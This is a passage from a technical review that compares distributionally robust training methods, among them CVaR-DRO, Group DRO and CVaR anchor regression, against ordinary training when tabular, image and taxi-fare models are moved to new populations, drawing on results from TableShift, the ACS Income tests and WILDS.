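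The two methods' results come from different experiments. Kim and colleagues took the CVaR-DRO results from *Latent Score-Based Reweighting for Robust Classification on Imbalanced Tabular Data* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) but trained the ERM network themselves, using the same classifier without its reweighting. Differences in code or tuning could account for part of the gap between the methods. But an effect that was the same on every population would not explain why CVaR-DRO did better than ERM on average on the population it was trained on and worse on average on new populations.

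Other methods that use no group labels also lost accuracy when they moved. This table shows average worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Within states | Between states | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM network | 63.7% | 62.6% | −1.1 |
| CVaR-DRO | 66.4% | 60.9% | −5.5 |
| χ²-DRO | 65.0% | 60.9% | −4.1 |
| KL-DRO | 65.0% | 61.2% | −3.8 |
| JTT | 62.3% | 59.0% | −3.3 |
| XGBoost | 66.1% | 64.3% | −1.7 |

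KL-DRO uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to limit its uncertainty set. All three DRO methods beat the ERM network on the training population but did worse than it on new populations. XGBoost, an ordinary tree ensemble, nearly matched CVaR-DRO on the training population and scored 3.4 points higher when the models were trained in one state and tested in another. A developer who wanted a model to use in several states would have done better by changing the type of model than by changing the training objective.

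On five more tabular datasets, CVaR-DRO also had little advantage over ERM that could transfer to new populations. When the training and test data came from the same source, its worst-group accuracy averaged 45.6%, against 44.7% for ERM. CVaR-DRO did better on three of the datasets and worse on two.

In one experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small part of TabPFN with χ²-DRO at five values of α, using the same code and data each time. Setting α = 1 gives ERM, and smaller values allow more weight on high losses. Averaged over all six state tests, worst-group accuracy was 65.3% at α = 1, 63.3% at α = 0.6, and between 59% and 60% at α = 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Because only α changed, the objective itself must have caused the decline. The average mixes tests within and between states, so it does not show whether moving to a new state made the decline worse.

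### Fifteen shifts in tabular data

The TableShift benchmark covers a wider range of shifts. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Each target population is a domain missing from the training data, such as a different set of schools, a different region or people with a different level of education. The methods include CVaR-DRO, χ²-DRO and two forms of Group DRO, one that uses domains as groups and one that uses labels.

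TableShift tried 100 configurations of each method and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy on the source. It then measured the shift gap, the drop in accuracy from source to target. For the better of two tuned tree ensembles, the gap ranged from 1.25 points for predicting income in a different region to 34.5 points for predicting whether pupils at other schools would answer their next question correctly. TableShift includes only tasks with a statistically significant gap, so it can't be used to estimate how often accuracy falls on a new population.

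No method consistently beat ordinary tree ensembles on the target populations. The robust methods tended to have smaller gaps between source and target accuracy than ERM, but mainly because they were less accurate on the source. For example, if an ERM model scores 85% on the source and 79% on the target, and a robust model scores 80% and 78%, the robust model has a gap of 2 points instead of 6 but is worse on both populations. Target accuracy is therefore a better basis for comparing models than the size of the gap.

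Across all methods and tasks in TableShift, accuracy on the source and accuracy on the target had a correlation of 0.81, so models that were more accurate on the source were usually more accurate on the target. This agrees with the XGBoost results on ACS Income. TableShift does not measure worst-group accuracy, so the finding cannot be extended to it.

Tuning may have hurt the robust methods' results, because selecting by source accuracy favours the configurations that behave most like ERM, as the CelebA experiments showed. TableShift's results therefore show what a developer gets without target data, and a better selection rule might find a more useful robust model among the same candidates. The DRO methods also ran only on simple neural networks, apart from a small additional test with more advanced networks, which gave much the same results.

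### Whether inputs or labels changed

In TableShift, the size of the gap was most clearly related to label shift, a change in how common each label is, with a correlation of about 0.7. The four tasks with the largest label shifts also had the four largest gaps.

Like a change in group proportions, a change in label frequencies can lower accuracy even if the model recognises each label as accurately as before. In principle, robust training should help because it can raise accuracy on the label that becomes more common. However, the methods designed for label shift did not eliminate the gaps, and they often lowered accuracy on both populations.

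The researchers found no clear relation between the gap and either covariate shift or conditional shift. They tentatively suggest that changes in the inputs explain most of the gap that label shift and source accuracy do not explain.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, found by contrast that conditional shift, a change in the relation between input and label, accounted for most of the drop in performance between American states. They studied three tasks from the American Community Survey: predicting income, whether someone has moved house in the past year, and whether someone has public health insurance. Each task has 51 state-level tables, which gives 2,550 ordered pairs of source and target, or 7,650 across all three tasks. The researchers used a statistical method called DISDE to separate the effect of conditional shift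 from that of changed inputs in each pair.

These findings are partly compatible. If the inputs stay the same and high incomes become more common, the relation between input and label must have changed. This counts as a label shift under TableShift's measure and as a conditional shift under DISDE. But the two studies also cover different changes. Moving a model to another state leaves the survey questions and most kinds of people the same, while moving it from one type of college to another can change the inputs a lot.

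Zeng and colleagues included five DRO methods: CVaR-DRO, χ²-DRO, KL-DRO, Wasserstein DRO and Unified-DRO, which combines several kinds of uncertainty set. They chose every method's settings using 32 labelled examples from the target state, so these comparisons do not depend on source validation accuracy. They also cite WhyShift, a 2023 benchmark in which Jiashuo Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of populations, as evidence that DRO is ineffective against real shifts in tabular data.

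In Zeng and colleagues' own tests, the strongest competitor was a small ERM network that used embeddings as inputs. A language model produced each embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, from a person's record written out as sentences. Zeng and colleagues counted the pairs of states in which the best method led the second-best by more than 1 point. The network with embeddings won 85% of these pairs for income, 78% for moving house and 45% for public insurance. The five DRO methods shared the remaining wins with tree ensembles and every other method that used the original table.

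Embeddings might help with conditional shift by adding background knowledge about the recorded features. On the 500 pairs with the largest conditional shifts, they raised the network's macro F1 score by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 points for moving house, but lowered it for public insurance. Macro F1 averages performance on the two labels and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

### Patients unlike those in the training data

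Seven of the TableShift tasks concern health. The table shows how much accuracy the better of the two tree ensembles lost on patients from the domain left out of training.

| What the model predicts | How the new patients differ | Loss of accuracy (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital after admission to intensive care | Insurance type | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Sepsis within the next six hours | Length of stay | 6.1 | 0.1 |
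| Readmission of a diabetic patient within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| High lead level in a child's blood | Poverty level | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| High blood pressure | Body mass index | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Long stay in intensive care | Insurance type | 3.4 | 1.5 |

CVaR-DRO and χ²-DRO do not need domain labels, so they could run on all seven tasks. Group DRO with domains as groups needs at least two domains in the training data, which only the two intensive-care tasks, readmission, and diabetes had. No method eliminated the gap on those tasks.

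If the inputs include or reveal a patient's race or insurance type, CVaR's guarantee does not cover the target population at any α. CVaR-DRO might still help if the new patients resemble the training patients with the highest losses.

Average accuracy is also a weak measure of medical benefit. A robust model that identified more of the patients who die, but raised more false alarms, could be more useful despite having a lower average accuracy. To find out whether it is, researchers would need to report missed cases and false alarms separately for each group of new patients.

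The tasks also provide little evidence of how well a model would work at another hospital. They divide patients by insurance, race or health within existing datasets, while a new hospital may have different equipment, record-keeping and treatment. Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides, tests models on data from a new hospital.

### Images with several shifts at once

Jeon and colleagues studied concurrent shifts using Camelyon17, wildlife camera photographs and satellite images. These real datasets often combine several changes. For instance, the wildlife test photographs come from cameras absent from the training data, and some species are much rarer than others.

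To study such combinations under control, the researchers also built shifts from five datasets with labelled attributes. Their target data always contained every combination of attributes equally often. They changed the source data in three ways:

- A spurious correlation ties an attribute to the label, such as one background colour for each shape.
- Low data drift makes some values of an attribute rare.
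- An unseen data shift removes some values altogether.

They applied these changes separately and in combination, using different attributes for each. This produced 33 source datasets from each of the five collections. With the three real datasets, the study has 168 pairs.

Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but combining a hard shift with easier ones was often no worse than the hard shift alone. Methods that helped with one type of shift also tended to help with the others, even if their designers had only one type in mind. This helps a developer who cannot tell which shift to expect, but it is not an argument for worst-case training, because Group DRO, which targets rare groups, scored about the same as the plain network on the built datasets.

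Data augmentation, which randomly changes training images (for example, their colours or contrast), did best overall on both the artificial and the realistic datasets. One reason may be that it can create inputs that the source data lacks, such as darker tissue slides, while CVaR-DRO can only reweight existing ones.

Broader evidence from images and text supports the same conclusion. Jeon and colleagues summarise the results from the ten WILDS datasets as showing that existing methods for generalising to new data cope poorly with realistic shifts. They also cite a separate study in which carefully tuned ERM outperformed methods designed to generalise across domains. Most of this evidence concerns Group DRO and related methods, so it is only indirect evidence about CVaR-DRO.

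### Gains that carried over

Some robust methods kept their advantage in a new state. One of them, LSR, was designed by Tong and colleagues and needs no group labels. It estimates how densely the training examples are packed around each person and gives more weight to people in sparse regions, regardless of their losses. Tong and colleagues argue that giving more weight to misclassified examples does not correct the underlying imbalance in the data.

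In the ACS Income tests, LSR averaged 69.0% worst-group accuracy within states and 65.2% between states, ahead of the ERM network in both cases. It led ERM by 2.6 points from Arizona to Massachusetts and by 7.8 points from Michigan to Arizona, but trailed it by 2.6 points from Massachusetts to Michigan.

CVaR-DRO, χ²-DRO, KL-DRO and JTT also did worse than ERM when trained in Massachusetts and tested elsewhere. The ERM network trained there had a worst-group accuracy only 7 points below its mean group accuracy, compared with about 18 points in Arizona and Michigan. Reweighting had less to correct in Massachusetts, but it still reduced the influence of typical cases. When tested in the state where it was trained, CVaR-DRO helped in Arizona and Michigan, where the gap was larger, but not in Massachusetts. A developer can measure this gap if some of the source data have group labels, but three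 states are too few to show how well the gap predicts the benefit elsewhere.

CVaR training has also kept its advantage under some artificial shifts, such as the reversed class proportions that Curi and colleagues used to test ADA-CVaR. In those tests, the class that was rare in training became common in testing but contained the same kind of data, so high training losses could help identify cases that would matter later. Training losses are a weaker guide when the members of a group are different in the new population.

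### Telling the causes apart

A gain could disappear on a new population for at least four reasons: chance, tuning on the source, kinds of people missing from the source, and conditional shift. Most benchmarks change several of these at once, so a poor result is not enough to identify the cause.

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out, because it only takes more runs. In the ACS Income tests, worst-group accuracy under either method typically had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points between runs. Researchers would need about 25 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the 5% significance level. Three runs of each method can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Giving both methods the same data splits and starting parameters can reduce the number of runs needed, because it removes some of the variation from the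 comparison.

More runs do not remove the error from a small test set. The within-state tests used between 3,328 and 5,001 people, only a fraction of whom were in the smallest group. If that group had 200 members and a true accuracy of 60%, its measured accuracy would have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. This error is much smaller in the tests between states, which used the whole target table of at least 33,277 people.

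To isolate the effect of tuning, researchers could train one set of models and select from it twice, first with source data and then with labelled target data. If CVaR-DRO beat ERM only when selected with target data, then tuning on source data had missed a useful model. TableShift selected models only with source data, and Zeng and colleagues only with target data. DRO performed weakly in both studies, which suggests that tuning is not the whole explanation. But a validation set of 32 target examples is noisy. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would often score from 73% to 87% on it, so a search over many configurations could easily miss the best one. Averaging over thousands of pairs reduces this noise but does not make the selected models any better.

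Measuring the effect of missing groups requires a controlled dataset. Jeon and colleagues make an attribute value rare in one version of the source data and remove it in another, keeping the target fixed. If a robust method helps when the value is rare but not when it is absent, the missing data are responsible. TableShift always leaves out the target domain, so researchers cannot use it to separate the effect of missing groups from the effect of a changed relation between input and label.

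Conditional shift is the hardest kind of shift to isolate in real data, because some relevant inputs may be unrecorded. One approach is to compare the labels of people from the two populations who have the same recorded inputs. Another is to train a second model on the target population. If that model does much better there than the source model on inputs common to both populations, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed.

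The second approach needs a suitable measure of performance. In Michigan, the ERM network trained in Massachusetts had a mean group accuracy of 79.1%, while the one trained in Michigan had 75.7%. This does not mean that Massachusetts data describe Michigan better, because ERM minimises the average loss over its training population, whereas mean group accuracy gives every group the same weight whatever its size. To detect a conditional shift, the researchers would have to compare the networks' average loss, which both were trained to reduce.

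The income results suggest that conditional shift is not the only reason for CVaR-DRO's losses. On the same three moves between states, Group DRO with true group labels averaged 76.0% worst-group accuracy, against 62.6% for ERM. A worst-case objective still helped despite the changes between states when training and model selection could use the right groups.

### A few labelled examples from the target

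A developer who can label even a few cases from the new population can learn the direction of a conditional shift from them, instead of guarding against every direction the uncertainty set allows, as CVaR-DRO must.

Suppose everyone in the data has the same recorded inputs, and 30% of those in the source earn more than $50,000. ERM predicts a 30% chance of a high income. With α = 0.5, the uncertainty set includes targets with anywhere from 0% to 60% high earners, and a prediction of 50% has the lowest CVaR. The table gives the average cross-entropy loss for three possible targets.

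| High earners in the target | ERM (predicts 30%) | CVaR-DRO (predicts 50%) | Prediction equal to the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 30% (as in the source) | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 60% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

CVaR-DRO does well if high incomes become much more common, but it does so by making an uninformative prediction. It does worse than ERM if nothing changes or if high incomes become rarer. With 32 labelled people from the target population, a developer could estimate a true rate of 60% to within about 9 points either way, enough to distinguish it from 30%. Real data contain many kinds of people, so 32 examples can't show what has changed for each kind. They help most when the change is simple, such as a general rise in wages.

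Zeng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their network on 32 labelled target examples, in addition to the 32 they used to select its settings. On the 500 pairs with the largest conditional shifts, this raised the score for public insurance by 5.4 points and put the network 2.2 points ahead of XGBoost. Across all 2,550 pairs for that task, the average gain was only 1.2 points. The choice of fine-tuning method mattered little, except that on public insurance, a method that adjusted only the description of the state scored several points lower than the others.

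The extra labels could also have improved model selection, so the researchers compared using 64 labelled examples entirely for selection with using half for selection and half for fine-tuning. The split was clearly better for moving house and public insurance, but made only a marginal difference for income.

The reason so few examples help is less clear. Zeng and colleagues start from a known bound on a model's error in the target population. One term in the bound is proportional to the lowest combined error any single model can achieve on both populations. In the example above, always predicting a low income is wrong for 30% of people in the source and 60% in a target where high earners have become the majority, for a combined error of 90%. Using a separate model for each population could reduce the total to 70%. Giving target examples more weight shrinks this term, but 32 examples against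 20,000 from the source carry very little weight. The researchers conjecture that the embeddings account for most of the improvement by making one model suit both states better.

The experiment does not settle whether a few target labels help more than a robust objective, because the fine-tuned network had embeddings as well as extra labels, while the CVaR-DRO network used the original table. A direct test would train one network with ERM and another with CVaR-DRO on the same inputs, then fine-tune both on the same target examples. If the ERM network then matched or beat the CVaR-DRO network, the labels would have made the robust objective unnecessary. If the CVaR-DRO network still did better, especially on the worst group, developers would have a reason to combine the robust objective with fine-tuning on target labels.

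Sometimes the labels arrive too late to be an alternative. A hospital that predicts sepsis within six hours could collect 32 outcomes in a few days, but one that predicts readmission within 30 days would have to wait about a month. A model that predicts which students will complete a degree might be in use for years before its first outcomes were available for training. A random sample also includes few members of a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the target population, a sample of 32 contains one or two of its members on average, and about one sample in five contains none.

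## Restricting the worst case to groups or environments

When income models were moved between states, Group DRO kept its advantage over ERM, but CVaR-DRO lost its own. Both methods train against a worst case, but CVaR-DRO can build it by putting extra weight on any individual example, while Group DRO can reweight only whole groups. Other methods similarly restrict reweighting to groups that an algorithm infers, or to environments such as hospitals and city zones.

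### Group DRO's objective and its weights

Group DRO minimises the worst-case loss over mixtures of the groups in any proportions. Since a mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses, the worst case is the group with the highest average loss.

The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues introduced keeps one weight per group. The weights start equal and always sum to one. Each step works as follows:

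1. Draw a group at random, then draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(step size × loss), and rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by its group's weight.

In the ten-point example, group A has an average loss of 0.29 and group B has an average loss of 1.2. If the losses stay the same, updating both groups' weights together with a step size of 0.1 raises B's weight from 50% to 52% after one update and to 71% after ten. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at every iteration, was unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the error of their gradual version shrinks as 1/√T over T steps. Their version takes less than 5% longer to run than ERM.

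For convex losses, some set of group weights, held fixed throughout training, leads to the Group DRO solution, but finding those weights means solving the Group DRO problem first. For nonconvex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points and one parameter, where Group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

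### Fewer worst cases, but more extreme ones

At α = 0.2, the ten-point model has a CVaR of 1.8 and a Group DRO objective of 1.2, which is group B's average loss. The gap between CVaR and B's average loss made CVaR a poor guide to the two hypothetical changes to the model, and Group DRO removes that gap. Reducing the loss on B's easier case to zero leaves CVaR unchanged but lowers the Group DRO objective to 1.0. Helping A's hard case at the expense of B's lowers CVaR but raises the Group DRO objective to 1.35.

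If every group has a share of at least α, CVaR's uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups, so the Group DRO objective is never higher than CVaR. If a group's share is below α, Group DRO can cover shifts that CVaR does not. On Waterbirds, CVaR at α = 0.2 covers populations with up to 5.8% waterbirds on land, while Group DRO covers any share. But Group DRO is much more restricted in other respects, because four groups give it only three independent weights, compared with 4,794 when all 4,795 images are reweighted individually. It therefore cannot increase the weight of mislabelled images individually.

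The drawback is that Group DRO assumes the mix of cases within each group stays fixed. A target population made up entirely of cases like B's hard one has a loss of 2.0, well above the Group DRO objective of 1.2. CVaR at α = 0.1 covers that population. The mix within groups can also change between states, so Group DRO's good results in the ACS Income tests were not guaranteed.

### Allowing for shifts within a group

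Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, let the opponent change the groups themselves as well as their proportions. Their uncertainty set has two levels:

target = a mixture of groups in any proportions, where each group lies within a distance ε_g of its training version

The distance is the infinite-order Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the furthest any example has to move to turn one version of the group into the other. Jo and colleagues measure it between the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, where nearby points should have similar meanings. Examples keep their labels when they move.

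The radius for a group with n training examples is ε/√n, so smaller groups have larger radii. On Waterbirds, the radius for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times that for a group of 3,500. Training adds one step to Group DRO: before each update, the algorithm moves the example's representation one step in the direction that raises its loss, and pulls it back if it leaves the allowed radius. The result is an upper bound on the worst case, because some points within the radius may not correspond to any real image.

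To test this, Jo and colleagues changed the rare group between training and testing. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Dataset | Rare group in training | Rare group in testing | Group DRO | Hierarchical set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Upright red digits from 5 to 9 | The same digits, rotated by 90° | 65.9% ± 8.2 | 71.8% ± 2.8 |
| Waterbirds | Waterfowl on land | Seabirds on land | 91.7% ± 0.3 | 93.7% ± 0.2 |
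| CelebA | Blond men without glasses | Blond men with glasses | 59.8% ± 3.2 | 72.1% ± 2.0 |

The result is clearest on CelebA. On the original dataset, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% and the hierarchical method 90.4%, so the added glasses lowered their accuracy by about 30 and 18 points. Group DRO's average accuracy barely changed, from 92.6% without the shift to 92.4% with it, because blond men count for less than 1% of the average. On the digits, the gain is smaller than the variation between Group DRO's runs.

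Both methods did slightly worse on the original Waterbirds dataset than on the shifted one. Jo and colleagues attribute this to three landbird species that the original dataset labels as waterbirds. After they corrected those labels, Group DRO reached 94.1% and the hierarchical method 95.1% on the unshifted data. The change from waterfowl to seabirds therefore lowered their scores by 2.4 and 1.4 points.

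CVaR's guarantee would not cover the CelebA test at any α, because the training data contained no blond men with glasses. The hierarchical set can include such cases, but the developer still needs group labels and has to choose ε without knowing how far the groups will shift.

### Estimating groups by clustering

Where nobody has recorded the groups, a developer can look for clusters in a model's internal representations. Sohoni and colleagues did this in 2020 with GEORGE, which clusters the examples within each label and then runs Group DRO on the clusters. Kim and colleagues adapt TabPFN in a similar way:

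1. Compute TabPFN's embedding of every training row.
2. Within each label, divide the embeddings into clusters with k-means, which assigns each row to the nearest of k centres.
3. Treat each combination of label and cluster as a group.
4. Give TabPFN 70% of the training rows as its labelled examples, and run Group DRO on the other 30%.
5. Keep the version with the highest accuracy on the worst estimated group in the validation data.

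The number of clusters comes from the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. This gave two clusters per label, or four groups in all, on every dataset.

TabPFN classifies a new row by a weighted vote of its labelled rows. Step 4 changes only a small network that rescales the new row's representation before TabPFN compares it with the labelled rows, which changes how the votes are weighted. For minority cases in the earlier TabPFN simulation, the median share of voting weight on rows from their own group rose from 23% to 56% after adaptation. For majority cases, it fell from 97% to 64%.

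The next table gives worst-group accuracy before and after adaptation. The last column gives the same method's accuracy with true group labels. The five benchmarks are Adult and datasets on bank marketing, credit card defaults, online shopping and taxi rides.

| Test | TabPFN | Estimated groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks, average | 47.9% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| ACS Income within states, average | 66.8% | 71.1% | 77.2% |
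| Arizona to Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% | 78.0% |
| Massachusetts to Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% | 76.4% |
| Michigan to Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% | 76.3% |
| ACS Income between states, average | 64.2% | 68.3% | 76.9% |

On the five benchmarks, estimated groups worked almost as well as true ones, and mean group accuracy also rose, from 73.8% to 79.3%. The improvement seems to come from restricting the worst case to groups. When Kim and colleagues trained the same small network with χ²-DRO over individual examples, average worst-group accuracy was 47.3% at α = 1, 47.2% at α = 0.6 and below 38% at smaller values of α.

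Every estimated group has a single label, so the method might just be correcting for a rare label. Fine-tuning all of TabPFN with extra weight on the rarer label gave a worst-group accuracy of only 48.4%, which is evidence against this explanation. But that experiment also trained different parameters with different settings, so it does not rule the explanation out.

The move from Massachusetts to Michigan is the exception, with a loss of 5.4 points. Moving to a new state is probably not the main cause, because the adapted model also lost 6.1 points when tested in Massachusetts. Kim and colleagues repeated the test on four other tabular foundation models, and each lost between 4.9 and 13.3 points of accuracy. With true groups, all five models gained accuracy. The researchers suggest that the estimated groups did not match the ones used for evaluation. There was also less to correct in Massachusetts,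 as with the ERM network.

A developer without group labels could not easily have foreseen this, because both training and model selection rely on the estimated groups. Changing the number of clusters has mixed effects. Increasing it from two per label to eight lowered average worst-group accuracy on the five benchmarks from 72.6% to 61.4%, while increasing it from two to four raised that accuracy within the states from 71.1% to 73.0%.

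### Several sources in place of groups

The second version of the method, which Kim and colleagues call multi-source, varies the relation between input and label. It starts with up to ten subsets of the labelled rows, which are either clusters or random samples of a fifth of the rows. TabPFN uses each subset to predict label probabilities for the remaining training rows. The model learns to match a mixture of these predictions, while the opponent chooses the proportions that are worst for the model and can also shift each row's embedding slightly.

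With clustered subsets, this version averaged 69.3% worst-group accuracy on the five benchmarks, below the 72.6% for estimated groups. It did better between states, with 71.9% against 68.3%. Its accuracy from Massachusetts to Michigan was 70.5%, only 1.3 points below unadapted TabPFN.

It is less clear why the method works. Random subsets, which differ from one another only by chance, also averaged 69.3% on the benchmarks. On Adult, validation accuracy was 70.4% with or without the allowed shift in the embeddings. Part of the gain may come from stopping training when accuracy on the worst estimated group is highest, which both versions do.

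### How much of the model to train

Kim and colleagues also compared training different parts of TabPFN on the five benchmarks, using either ERM or Group DRO with estimated groups:

| Part trained | Share of parameters | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, Group DRO | Time with Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling network | 0.016% | 47.3% | 72.6% | 24 seconds |
| Added input layer | 0.06–0.16% | 45.5% | 66.6% | 44 seconds |
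| Whole decoder | 0.8% | 48.7% | 71.9% | 24 seconds |
| Everything except the decoder | 99.2% | 48.4% | 68.9% | 241 seconds |
| Whole model | About 100% | 48.0% | 69.0% | 247 seconds |

The objective mattered much more than the number of parameters trained. Group DRO led ERM by 21 to 25 points in every row, while the choice of which parameters to train changed the Group DRO result by at most 6 points. The Group DRO runs also used the estimated groups to choose when to stop, which may account for part of their lead. A developer can get the benefit by training only 8,320 of the 53 million parameters, which cuts peak memory use from 10.3 to 1.1 gigabytes.

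### CVaR over environments

A dataset often records where each example came from, such as a hospital or a city zone, even when nobody knows the demographics. CVaR over these environments calculates each one's average loss, or risk, and then averages the risks of the worst fraction α. At α = 1 it is ERM. When α is so small that only the worst environment counts, it is Group DRO with environments as groups.

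This objective has a flaw when some environments are noisier than others. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, shows this by splitting the risk under squared error into two parts. A residual is the true value minus the prediction, and for each environment:

risk = (mean residual)² + variance of the residuals

The first part is large when the model's predictions are systematically too high or too low there. The second reflects how unpredictable the individual outcomes are.

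For example, a model might be used at ten hospitals of equal size. At eight of them, its predictions are right on average and its residuals have a variance of 1. At the ninth, the variance is also 1, but the predictions are 2 units too low on average. At the tenth, the predictions are right on average, but the variance is 6. The squared-error risks are therefore 1 at the first eight hospitals, 5 at the ninth and 6 at the tenth. CVaR over environments with α = 0.1 puts all its weight on the tenth hospital, where it may be impossible to do better, and none on the systematic error at the ninth.

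### CVaR anchor regression

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in 2021, penalises systematic errors separately from noise. It minimises the average variance plus γ times the average squared mean residual. Londschien replaces the second average with a CVaR:

objective = average variance + γ × CVaR of the squared mean residuals

For the ten hospitals, the average variance is 1.5. The squared mean residual averages 0.4, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 4, all from the ninth hospital. The tenth hospital's noise still counts in the average variance but gets no extra weight.

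The guarantee assumes that the inputs, the outcome and any hidden factors depend on one another linearly, that these dependencies are the same in every environment, and that each environment adds a fixed shift to some of these variables. Under these assumptions, the objective equals the highest expected squared error over a specific set of shifts.

For ordinary anchor regression, this set is an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the average squared shift in each direction. For the CVaR version, it is a union of ellipsoids, one for every reweighting that CVaR allows. If α is no larger than the smallest environment's share, the set contains all the training shifts, their opposites and every point between them, multiplied by √γ. With γ = 4, it includes shifts twice as large as any in the training data. CVaR over environments has no such guarantee for larger shifts, because it only reweights the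 training environments.

The guarantee covers shifts combined with the average noise. A new environment that is both shifted and unusually noisy can have a risk above the bound.

### An example with rare shifts

Londschien illustrates the method with two inputs and two hidden factors that affect both the inputs and the outcome. In 90% of the data, the environment shifts the first input up or down by 1. In the other 10%, it shifts the second input up or down by 3. The outcome's noise has a variance of 2 in the common environments and 1 in the rare ones.

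The average squared shift is 0.9 for both inputs, since 0.9 × 1² = 0.1 × 3². The ellipsoid is therefore a circle, and ordinary anchor regression has to use γ = 10 to cover the rare shifts. It then also guards against shifts of 3 in the first input, which never moved by more than 1. CVaR anchor regression with α = 0.1 covers the rare shifts with γ = 1. Solving the example exactly gives these risks:

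| Method | Risk in common environments | Risk in rare environments |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares (ERM) | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| CVaR over environments, α = 0.1 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, α = 0.1, γ = 1 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

CVaR anchor regression has lower risk than ordinary anchor regression in both kinds of environment. CVaR over environments performs almost the same as least squares, because the extra noise in the common environments hides the systematic error in the rare ones.

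The best method depends on how the noise is distributed across future environments. If the rare environments stay less noisy, CVaR over environments has the lowest worst-case risk, 3.21, as expected. But if a future environment combines the rare shift with the average noise, its risk is 4.11 under that method and 3.35 under CVaR anchor regression.

The CVaR version does not always help. If the training shifts already follow an elliptical pattern, it gives the same solution as ordinary anchor regression with a larger γ, but the estimate is less precise. It also overestimates the squared mean residual of small environments. With n examples, the estimate is too high by the variance divided by n, on average. An environment with 10 examples and a variance of 6 therefore appears to have a squared systematic error of 0.6 even if the true one is zero. Small, noisy environments can enter the tail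 this way, which partly brings back the flaw the method was meant to remove. Londschien describes a correction, but it makes the objective non-convex.

### New York taxis before and during the pandemic

Londschien tested the method on New York taxi fares. The models predicted the logarithm of the total charge from the trip's distance, duration, time of day and other details. They trained on about 6 million trips from July 2019, with the 261 pickup zones as environments. The test data were 202,790 trips from 235 zones in April 2020, when the pandemic had changed how people used taxis.

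The test covered a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network. For all three, lowering α and γ together reduced the average risk in the worst tenth of zones while the overall average stayed about the same. Because this measure includes each zone's noise, the method's objective does not directly target it.

The experiment compared the method with ordinary anchor regression, so it does not show whether the method beats Group DRO or CVaR over environments. Londschien matched the models by their average risk in April 2020, but a developer in 2019 would have had to choose α and γ without those data. The proof also covers only linear models, so the results for trees and neural networks rest on the experiment alone.

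### Other answers to unequal noise

Minimax regret, which minimises the worst-case regret instead of the worst-case loss, is another way to handle unequal noise. If no model can get the risk at the tenth hospital below 6, the regret there is zero and training can concentrate on the ninth.

Maximin effects, a related approach that Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed in 2015, compare the model with a simple baseline. They maximise the smallest amount of variance that the model explains in any environment. Zhenyu Wang and colleagues extended this approach from linear to general models in 2026. Their method is a conditional form of Group DRO, in which the opponent mixes the environments' relations between input and outcome but does not change the inputs.

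Londschien points out that subtracting a fixed reference, as both approaches do, removes noise that affects every model equally, such as random variation in the outcome, but not noise that affects some models more than others. For example, if the inputs are noisier in some environments, a model that relies heavily on them has higher variance there than one that does not.

### What each method has to know

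Each of these methods replaces CVaR's broad uncertainty set with an assumption about how populations differ. The table lists each assumption and a shift that would violate it.

| Method | What the developer must supply | A shift that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | A group label for every training example | The mix of cases within a group changes |
| Hierarchical set | Group labels and a radius | Members of a group change by more than the radius allows |
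| Group DRO with estimated groups | Embeddings whose clusters match the groups that matter | A badly served group that is spread across the clusters becomes more common |
| Multi-source version | Subsets whose relations between input and label differ as future populations might | The new relation is unlike any mixture of theirs |
| CVaR over environments | The environment of every example, and the smallest share to protect | A new environment is unlike any mixture of the old ones |
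| Minimax regret | Groups or environments, and the lowest achievable loss in each | A new environment is unlike any mixture of the old ones |
| CVaR anchor regression | The environment of every example, α and γ | The inputs affect the outcome differently, or shift in a direction that no training environment did |
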